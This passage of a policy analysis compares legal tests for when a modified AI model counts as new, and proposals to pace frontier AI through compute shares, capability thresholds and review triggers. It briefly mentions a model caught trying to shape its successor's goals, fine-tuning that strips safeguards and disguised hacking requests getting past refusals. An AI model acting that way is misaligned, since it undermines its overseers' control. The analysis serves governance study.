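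Compute records can narrow the possible explanations for a model's capabilities. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that a customer's total compute sets an upper limit on any single training run. If a company used 10^24 FLOP in total and its model matches one that took 5 × 10^26, it may have used a teacher model, an open base model or better methods. MIRI measured catch-up progress of 16-fold to 60-fold per year. At those rates, a 500-fold saving would take about 1.5 to 2.25 years, though some of that progress may itself come from distillation.

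A developer can train on other models' outputs unintentionally. Guo and colleagues say they put no synthetic data into the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3's base model, but some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any model trained on recent web text probably inherits a little from many earlier models. A ledger that counted every trace would give nearly all new models the same enormous total, so it would need a minimum, such as a share of the training tokens that the developer knowingly took from one teacher. Developers could stay below that share by using several teachers, unless the rule also limited the total from all of them.

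## Legal tests for when a modified model is a new model

Several AI laws give a model's developer duties, such as publishing documents or assessing risks. When one company modifies another's model, these laws raise the question of whether the result is a new model and who owes those duties. None of them limits how far a new model may exceed an earlier one, but someone drafting such a limit could borrow their tests to define a model generation. The tests are based on the compute used for the modification, the model's ancestry, its abilities and risks, its purpose, or the name on the product.

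### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company or person that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act accepts that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but does not specify when this makes them providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest a number. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if

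M > C / 3

where M is the training compute of the modification and C is that of the original model.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission expects few modifications at present to reach one third of the original model's training compute, and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. Cursor's Composer 2.5 may already exceed the threshold, since its further training may have used almost six times as much compute as training the Kimi base model did, or about 17 times the threshold.

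Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If a modifier can't estimate this amount and can't be expected to know it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original training compute, in FLOP | Threshold if the modifier knows it | Threshold if the modifier doesn't |
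|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 (no systemic risk) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 2 × 10^25 (systemic risk) | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 × 10^26 (systemic risk) | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In all three examples the fallback is stricter, and for the largest model it is 20 times as strict. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause its customers to count as providers when they otherwise would not.

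The duties of a modifier who counts as a new provider also depend on the original model. If that model doesn't have systemic risk, the modifier only has to document the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission, testing the model and reducing its risks.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers (2025)* points out that a company can avoid such a threshold by stopping fine-tuning just below it, and that the threshold misses modifications that need little compute but increase risk, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards.

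The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, add prohibitions and strengthen enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no amended version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but mentions no change to the one-third test.

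### Ancestry

The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. For the provider's own work, the European Commission uses a life-cycle rule. The life cycle begins with the large pretraining run, and everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that such work never creates a new model. Even if a provider used five times the pretraining compute on reinforcement learning, the result would legally be the same model.

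The provider's duties continue for the whole life of the model, so this is less of a loophole than it seems. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. It must also keep the model's documents up to date. The Commission can therefore require a new assessment without calling an update a new model. An increment limit, however, needs a second model, or at least a second version, to compare with the first. If it used the life-cycle rule, it would not restrict anything a developer did between pretraining runs.

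It can also be unclear who is modifying the model. A customer may fine-tune a model through the developer's programming interface without holding the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control of the weights may be an important factor.

New York briefly had a rule for distilled models. Its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student model in the previous section's compute ledger took 10^24 FLOP to train, so the rule would not have covered it on that basis. If the teacher's inference also counts, the total is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just enough for the rule to apply.

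Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment to the RAISE Act removed both the distillation clause and the cost threshold. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Under the EU guidelines, a provider checking whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including samples it discarded, but may leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. The student in the ledger would therefore count as 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, although its teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A provider that merges models must also count the compute used to train the weights it combined.

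### Fixed compute thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model partly by training compute above 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110, now revoked, left open whether fine-tuning counted toward its own 10^26 threshold.

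Under California's definition, a model can become a frontier model long after its first release. Suppose the original training took 8 × 10^25 operations and each later update takes 8 × 10^24. The total is 8.8 × 10^25 after the first update, 9.6 × 10^25 after the second and 1.04 × 10^26 after the third, which crosses the threshold of 10^26. After that, the model's total compute no longer helps distinguish one version from the next. The amended RAISE Act follows California's approach to defining a frontier model.

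California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it would have remained a derivative of the original. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model, which would exclude new prompts and tools. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, SB 1047's compute threshold is close to the EU's, which is one third of the original's training compute (3.3 × 10^25). If the original took 10^27, the EU's threshold rises to 3.3 × 10^26, while SB 1047's would have stayed the same.

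In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP instead of assigning duties. It would also require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

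Such a ban is hardest to apply to models that already exist. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed ceiling. If the ban applied to a model's total compute, nobody could train R1 any further. If it applied only to each new run, without a lower ceiling for post-training, developers could repeatedly add almost a quarter of R1's original compute. A treaty that allows people to keep using such models therefore needs a strict limit on post-training them, preferably on the total compute across successive runs.

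### Changes in capability or risk

In the European Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original compute is an "indicative criterion" for such a change, but the Commission says that each case still needs individual assessment. A modification that used little compute but created a dangerous ability could therefore arguably make the modifier a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

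*Defining AI Models and AI Systems (2026)* finds it still unclear how much a model must change to count as a new general-purpose model under the Act. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test in which compute is only one element.

SB 53 doesn't set a numerical threshold either. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The Act doesn't define the phrase, so the developer makes the initial decision about whether a change qualifies, though a large gain in hacking ability presumably would. A separate California law on disclosing training data applies to each "substantial modification", according to CalMatters.

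A study for the Commission's research service considered how to measure the change directly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest giving the original and modified models a score in each of several broad abilities, then calculating the distance between the two sets of scores:

d₁ = Σ |C(new, i) − C(old, i)|

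Here C(new, i) and C(old, i) are the new and old models' scores for ability i. An alternative, d∞, is the largest difference for any one ability. Suppose each of three updates raises a model's scores in mathematics and writing by 1 point, and a fourth raises its hacking score by 6.

| Update | d₁ from the previous version | d₁ from the original | d∞ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 1 |
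| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer d₁ because the distances of successive updates add up to the total distance. The four updates contribute 2, 2, 2 and 6, for a total of 12, so a developer can't make the total look smaller by splitting the work. This holds only while each score keeps moving in the same direction. If one update raises the mathematics score by 3 and the next lowers it by 3, the steps add up to 6 but the final distance is zero.

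The formula also counts losses as change. A model that lost most of its mathematical ability would be far from the original and might count as new, whereas an increment limit should count only gains. d₁ can also understate the importance of a narrow change. If the threshold were 7, the fourth update's 6-point increase would not reach it on its own, although that increase could be extremely dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that comparing broad abilities is less suitable for changes that improve a model on only a few specific tasks.

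For narrow changes, the study describes a way to compare the two models' answers question by question. This can reveal changes in behaviour that don't affect the overall scores, but the result depends heavily on the questions. The study sets no threshold for either method because it treats that as a policy choice. According to the study, there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

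### Purpose and product names

The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of adapting a system designed for ordinary use to a high-risk field. The main duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. According to Legal 500, most systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

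Pacchiardi and colleagues note that this test doesn't transfer well to general-purpose models, because they have no single intended purpose. The same model can draft job advertisements and search for software flaws. A cap based on purpose would therefore miss most gains in capability, and could treat an unchanged model as a new generation because a customer found another use for it.

Product names are also a poor test of whether a model is new. A developer can sell several differently named products based on one pretraining run, and under the EU's life-cycle rule they are all the same model. A name or trademark helps to identify the provider, but it doesn't show how much the model has changed. Labels can matter more under SB 53, because a developer that calls something an update has to decide only whether the update is substantial. If a cap relied on version numbers, developers would soon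 keep the same number to avoid the cap.

### Changed medical devices

Medical device regulators have dealt with successive updates for much longer. In the United States, many devices reach the market through clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To get clearance, the manufacturer has to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. If the manufacturer later changes the device, it needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The manufacturer makes that judgement first, and documents its reasons if it decides against seeking a new clearance.

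Under FDA guidance, manufacturers should compare a changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid a review by dividing a large change into small ones. Cumulative counting for AI models works the same way, measuring the total gain since the last full review.

Manufacturers can also get changes approved in advance. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they could have. If a later change stays within the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need another clearance. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, changes to high-risk systems that keep learning in use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider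 specified and assessed them at the start.

A plan might allow monthly updates on programming tasks, each using no more than 2 percent of the original training compute, as long as the model's hacking score rises by no more than 1 point across all updates. An update that exceeds either limit would need a full review. This would spare developers a long wait for every small correction, and suits models they update continuously.

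The analogy has limits. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. A plan for AI models would therefore have to require testing every updated version before anyone uses it. A heart monitor also has a defined job, so its manufacturer knows what to test, whereas testers of a general-purpose model can easily overlook an ability.

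### Four modifications of one model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model is then modified four times, each time using 10 percent of that amount, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The first three modifications bring modest improvements. The fourth greatly increases the model's ability to hack.

| Test | First three modifications | Fourth modification |
|---|---|---|
| EU, the original provider does the work | Same model | Same model, but the provider must assess the new risk |
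| EU, another company does the work, each modification counted alone | 10% each, so below one third | 10%, so below one third, though the change in capability may still count |
| EU, another company does the work, modifications added up | 30% by the third, so below one third | 40%, so the company becomes a provider |
| EU, another company that can't learn or estimate the original compute | Above the fallback from the first modification | Above the fallback |
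| California's SB 53 | Probably no new report | Probably a new report |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), each modification counted alone | Derivative | Derivative |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), modifications added up | Separate covered model from the second | Separate covered model |
| MIRI researchers' draft treaty | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Purpose test for high-risk AI systems | No change | No change |
| FDA's test for changed devices, by analogy | Probably no new clearance | New clearance |

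The amended RAISE Act would treat the model as a frontier model from the start, because its original training exceeded 10^26 operations. The draft treaty is the easiest to apply, because each modification uses 20 times the compute the treaty allows in a single run.

In the EU, the answer depends on who modifies the model and what they know. If another company knows the original compute, it can complete three modifications without becoming a provider. If it cannot find out or estimate that figure, it becomes a provider at the first modification, because 2 × 10^25 is six times the fallback threshold. The guidelines don't specify whether a company should add up successive modifications. If four different companies make one each, none of them may have any earlier modifications of its own to count. The original provider might then be the only company with duties for the model, even though it had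 no part in the dangerous modification.

Adding up compute catches the fourth modification only because it comes last. If that modification, which increased hacking ability, had come first, the total would have been 10 percent at that point, and the company would have become a provider three modifications later, after a harmless update. If compute were added up under SB 1047, the second modification would have crossed the threshold in either order. Of the tests in the table, only those based on capability or risk respond to the modification that made the model more dangerous.

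Capability-based tests work only if someone notices the change. A developer that does not test for hacking, or tests with a poor harness, may conclude in good faith that the fourth modification was as minor as the other three. Compute tests avoid this problem because the developer can calculate the 10 percent threshold before training begins.

### Adapting the tests for a cap

An increment limit would need more precise definitions than these laws do. Under these laws, as with a compute filter, wrongly treating a small update as a new model usually causes only some extra paperwork or testing. Under an increment limit, the same mistake could also let a company start measuring again from a higher reference point.

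The laws also give a yes-or-no answer, while an increment limit has to measure how large a modification is. Modifications using 1 percent and 32 percent of the original compute both fall below the EU's threshold, so the Commission does not need to distinguish between them. An increment limit does, and it has to measure the original developer's updates the same way as an outsider's. Whether a modified model counts as new then matters much less, because cumulative counting works regardless of who made a version or what the developer calls it.

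The rule for adding up gains should still apply when a model passes from one company to another. Otherwise, each company could treat the version it received as a new starting point and use the whole allowance again. Requiring every modifier to keep a record of the last reviewed version would help, though regulators can't rely on people who download open weights to keep one.

A cap on compute would also need stricter accounting. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30 percent in either direction. Suppose a developer reports that its new model used twice the compute of its last one. If the true figure for the new model is 30 percent higher and the one for the old model is 30 percent lower, the ratio is

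2 × 1.3 / 0.7 = 3.7

If the errors go the other way, the ratio is only 1.1. This margin is reasonable for sorting models into broad classes, but it is wider than many of the increments a cap would have to enforce. Using the same counting method for both models would remove part of the error.

SB 53's report is due before deployment, which is too late if the danger begins when the developer's own staff start using the model. The EU's notification rule is a better precedent for a cap. A developer has to estimate its compute before the large pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, even if training has not finished. The EU AI Act may also apply to some models that a developer keeps for itself. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that internal models are exempt. The Commission's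 guidelines cover internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. An increment limit should also cover research use, since a company could otherwise use an unreviewed version to build the next one.

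## Rules that use both compute and capability

A two-stage rule uses training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance, to decide which models someone must test. A capability test then decides whether the developer may proceed. If the reference model is the last one to pass a full review, the two stages are

if c(new) / c(reviewed) ≥ k, test the new model

proceed only if m(new) − m(reviewed) ≤ d

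The first line works like the compute filters that Heim and Koessler defend, but its threshold is k times the compute of the developer's last reviewed model. Once every leading model has exceeded a fixed filter of 10^26 FLOP, the filter no longer helps regulators choose which model to examine next. A relative threshold avoids this problem. Setting k too low, like setting a fixed filter too low, only causes some unnecessary tests. If k is too high, untested progress builds up, though a later test may still catch it.

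### Reassessment triggers in company policies

Two developers wrote such triggers into their policies in 2023. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), even in the middle of a training run. It also promised tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company set its warning levels low enough to leave a margin of a sixfold rise in effective compute, wider than the fourfold interval between tests. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

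Neither policy limited the size of a step. Each let the company continue after a reassuring test result but required stronger safeguards first if the result was worrying.

Ho and colleagues' slope relating capability to compute gives a rough estimate of how much progress each trigger would allow without testing. A doubling of effective compute is worth about 2.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a fourfold rise about 5.5. Keeping untested progress below 5 points would require a k of at most 3.5. These figures are uncertain, since the slopes for individual generations of Llama models give between 3.3 and 7.1 points for a fourfold rise.

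Both companies later relied less on a compute multiple. In October 2024, Anthropic began requiring a full assessment when a model's gain on automated tests in risky fields was equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. OpenAI's April 2025 revision replaced the doubling with a list of cases that require assessment, including every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them, and updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite centres on risk reports and safety roadmaps, and drops the earlier pledge to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate.

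The newer wording covers distilled models and internal agents, which a compute trigger can easily miss. But the words "substantially" and "unexpectedly" let the company decide when a test is due.

### Amodei's capability thresholds

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. According to Diario TI, Amodei's second pacing essay, of 30 November, proposes letting regulators block training and internal use as well. Companies would have to assess their alignment, monitoring and security each time they started to train or internally use a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests.

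His fifth principle deals with pace. Instead of capping compute, he would have regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the principle in much the same way. In symbols, a regulator would block a model if

m(new) > X and s(new) < S(X)

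X is a capability threshold, s is the strength of the developer's safeguards, and S(X) is the strength the regulator requires beyond X. Amodei names no value for X and would leave the choice to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, with which Anthropic already works on testing. One argument for keeping such numbers out of a statute is that political institutions move slowly, as Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so a threshold that Congress had to amend would soon be out of date. But Congress would then be voting for a rule without knowing how strict it was.

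The safety half of the comparison is harder because s has no unit. One way to define "equivalent" is to multiply the share of attacks that succeed with the model's help by the share of hostile requests that get past its safeguards, and require that the product not rise. If the first share doubles, the second must halve. In OpenAI's tests, 41 percent of disguised hacking requests got past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals and 8.5 percent got past Astra's, so attacks with Astra's help could have succeeded almost five times as often as attacks with Sol's before the product rose. This calculation fails if attackers can retry until a request gets through, and it doesn't cover a thief who has the weights and can remove the refusals.

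Another part of the essay proposes something closer to an increment limit. Amodei wants an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares this to a control rod in a reactor. The rule would have to define "much more capable" and specify the model used for comparison. A company could avoid the wait by training a series of models that are each only somewhat more capable, unless the agency compared each one with the last model that had completed a waiting period.

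Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams reports that safety experts think his plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances, although it is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than the proposals of other large AI companies.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman published their statement on the same day. They write that OpenAI's core belief is that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future, and they give this belief as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The first of their two principles is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their argument that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits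 could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow.

The reference point here is humanity instead of an earlier model:

m(new) − m(people) ≤ X(t)

where X(t) is a limit that changes over time. A regulator would have to choose the people. A model may be far ahead of the average adult and slightly behind a specialist, and it may exceed everyone at mathematics while lacking an experienced manager's judgement. If the comparison group may use AI tools, the limit loosens with every new model, because the tools make people more capable. Perplexity cannot settle this by itself, since language models have long been better than people at predicting the next token.

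The second principle is close to Amodei's. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, together with other evaluations, the most promising basis for those thresholds. The conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing), because OpenAI finds that more capable models have become harder to monitor.

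The two plans differ mainly on who decides. OpenAI relies on standards agreed among companies and gives the government no specific role, according to Diario TI, while Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as in aviation and medicine. OpenAI also concedes that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment", Mint reports. If the companies interpret their own standards, the people making that judgement will be the ones who lose money when a model fails. OpenAI has felt this pressure itself, saying in a statement carried by NDTV Profit that its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

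### Limiting shares of compute

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed a different combination in August. The government would set minimum shares of computing power that a company must use for certain purposes, instead of limiting any model. For example, it could require 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Officials would then measure the best models, including unreleased ones, with something like the ECI and adjust the shares.

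Officials here use measured capability to adjust how much compute can go to capabilities research. If the government wants the index to rise by 7 points a year and it rises by 10, officials would raise the minimums, leaving less compute for capabilities research, and then measure again. Because they respond only after the gain, the method can correct a trend but cannot stop a particular model. AI Futures Project suggests including some private benchmarks to make the index harder to game.

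Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), published in November and also for the AI Futures Project, turned this into a more direct limit. It would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, and its main estimate uses 15 percent. The company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. The table compares a hypothetical company under this proposal with the August minimums.

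| Use of compute | Without a cap | After reallocation | August minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | At least 70% |
| Research without capability gains, mainly safety | 4% | 11% | At least 25% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% | No separate share |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | At most 5% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | No separate share |

Customer traffic that the company later trains on also counts as capabilities compute, which brings the hypothetical company's totals to 66 and 20 percent.

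A limit of this kind doesn't require anyone to define a model generation, choose a reference model or decide whether an update is substantial. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full online version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that a company disclose every two weeks all the compute it used in that time. Failed runs, experiments and the compute a teacher model uses in distillation all count when they happen. Under a cap on a single model's training compute, someone has to assign each of them to a model or leave it out.

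The limit controls research effort, so it doesn't bound the step from one model to the next. A company can put most of its 15 percent into one large run, or find a method that needs little compute, and still produce a large jump. The amount of compute used for capabilities can also grow while its share stays constant. Going from 66 to 15 percent cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4, but a company that triples its total compute every year returns to the old level in about 16 months.

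Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway period in which AI speeds up its own development) by a year. They expect a year to be too little on its own and want governments to use it to set up a more durable system.

### What counts as capabilities research

A cap on capabilities compute requires a definition of capabilities research instead of a definition of a new model. Larsen and Dean's broad definition covers compute with any positive effect on capabilities, including compute for work that also improves safety. The central cases are experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes.

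The proposers admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research and that many cases are borderline. A well-known example from outside their proposal is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, and companies then used it to turn language models into useful chatbots. A company that ran such a project today could sincerely call it safety research, but the definition's wording would make it capabilities research, along with much other safety work that makes models more dependable.

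Larsen and Dean reply that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has classified as something else. This aim is sensible, but it requires the auditor to estimate how much each borderline project will help future models. Suppose 10 percent of a company's compute is clearly for capabilities and another 10 percent is doubtful. Under a cap of 15 percent, the company complies only if the auditor counts no more than half of the doubtful compute as capabilities work.

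The August proposal gets around the classification by having companies publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the full cost while its rivals shared the benefit. AI Futures Project would begin with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do no harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the arrangement worked. Companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models people use. Auditors could approve exceptions to the publication rule, such as for code that would reveal a model's design.

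The November version keeps the same remedy on a smaller scale. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects that the company did not classify as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means percentage points of total compute, a company that reports using 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research might be using 21 percent.

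### Discretion against accuracy

| Rule | What someone has to judge | How well it follows danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the ratio of training compute | Which operations count | Loosely |
| Cap on the share for capabilities research | Whether borderline projects count | Loosely |
| Cap on a frozen capability index | Whether the test conditions are fair | Better, for the skills it includes |
| Capability thresholds with matching safeguards | Whether the safeguards are strong enough | Better still, if the judgement is sound |
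| Limit on a company's estimated risk | How likely an unprecedented disaster is | Directly, if the estimate is right |

The last row is AI Futures Project's ideal system. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. One illustrative limit is an average of 1 percent a month per company. With three companies, the total risk would reach about 40 percent after 17 months, which AI Futures Project calls enormously high. It contrasts this with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

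They prefer it anyway because a compute limit restricts safe and unsafe progress alike. If a company catches its model trying to shape its successor's goals, the best response is to withdraw that model, which slower training does not do. A risk limit also gives a company a reason to choose a less efficient design that people can monitor. According to the project's own modelling, a constant share of compute provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, but time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research.

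Rules that depend on assessors' judgement leave more room for error and favouritism. A cap on compute shares applies to every frontier company equally, so a government cannot use it to punish one it dislikes. Officials could still take a bribe to overlook hidden compute, but an investigator could show that the compute was there. Bias is much harder to prove when an assessor has put one company's risk at 0.8 percent and its rival's at 1.2 percent. Companies would also press assessors to find their models safe. The project therefore recommends starting with the simple limits and moving to the judgement-based ones as institutions become able to run them.

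Compute-based rules also require some judgment, because a compute share depends on how research is classified and even a FLOP ratio depends on counting rules. But an arithmetic rule leaves officials less room to favour a company. It also leaves them less room to act against a dangerous model that takes little compute to train.

The quality of any judgement also depends on what the assessors are allowed to see. Thezvi asks who would audit risk reports and decide whether they were good enough, and adds that outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. An assessor with limited access may miss a danger, or may assume the worst and block a harmless model.

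### Protection of incumbents

The companies asking for limits are the ones with the most to lose from new competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, also distrusts the regulator. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker, he calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and shut out everyone else.

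Supporters have defended their motives. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believes every signatory he knows is sincere. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of trying to capture the regulators. But a sincere person can still write a rule that protects the leading developer, so the rule's wording matters more than its supporters' motives.

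The other reply is to exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei cites SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply some or all of their provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It adds that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Revenue is also an awkward test for a cap on capability, because a well-funded newcomer can train a frontier model before it sells anything.

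Each design favors some companies over others. A trigger based on a company's last model most burdens newcomers, which may increase their compute tenfold and still be far behind the frontier. A 15 percent cap on capabilities research lets a company with ten times as many chips keep ten times as much research compute. A requirement to use 70 percent of compute to serve customers favors companies that already have them, while a newcomer might have to leave chips idle. Applying the rule only near the frontier removes most of these burdens from small companies until they catch up.

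Some critics have the opposite worry. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its essays propose, and Diario TI relays a report that a draft bill from the company in October would have overridden state laws. In his essay, Amodei now asks for a federal law that lets states go further. The two complaints are compatible, since a law can be lenient towards the companies that helped write it while burdening everyone else.

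### One combined rule and one release

A rule that combines the two stages could read as follows. The numbers are placeholders.

1. The rule covers any model, released or internal, that scores within 10 points of the best known model on a frozen capability index.
2. A full review is due when the compute that shaped the model reaches 1.5 times that of the developer's last reviewed model, when a short test shows a gain of 2 points overall or in any listed dangerous field, or when six months have passed. Developers run the short test after pretraining, at every doubling of reinforcement-learning compute, and before they use or release any modified version.
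3. An outside team tests the new model and the last reviewed one with equally good tools and the same budgets, and fine-tunes a copy of each.
4. The developer may use and release the model if it gains at most 5 points overall and 3 in each listed field.
5. Above either limit, an agency may grant an exception if safeguards have improved enough to offset the gain. It must use one published method for all companies and give its reasons.
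6. The outside team retests both models every six months, and the agency subtracts any newly discovered excess over the overall limit from the developer's next allowance.

Suppose a company called Larch has a reviewed model, Larch 4, that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Larch 5 takes 2.4 × 10^26 in pretraining and 0.8 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning, a total of 1.6 times as much. (Had the rule counted only pretraining, the ratio would have been 1.2 and the compute trigger would not have applied.)

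| Stage | Result for Larch 5 | How the stage can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | A ratio of 1.6, so Larch must plan for a full review | A distilled model or a better harness adds ability with little or no training compute |
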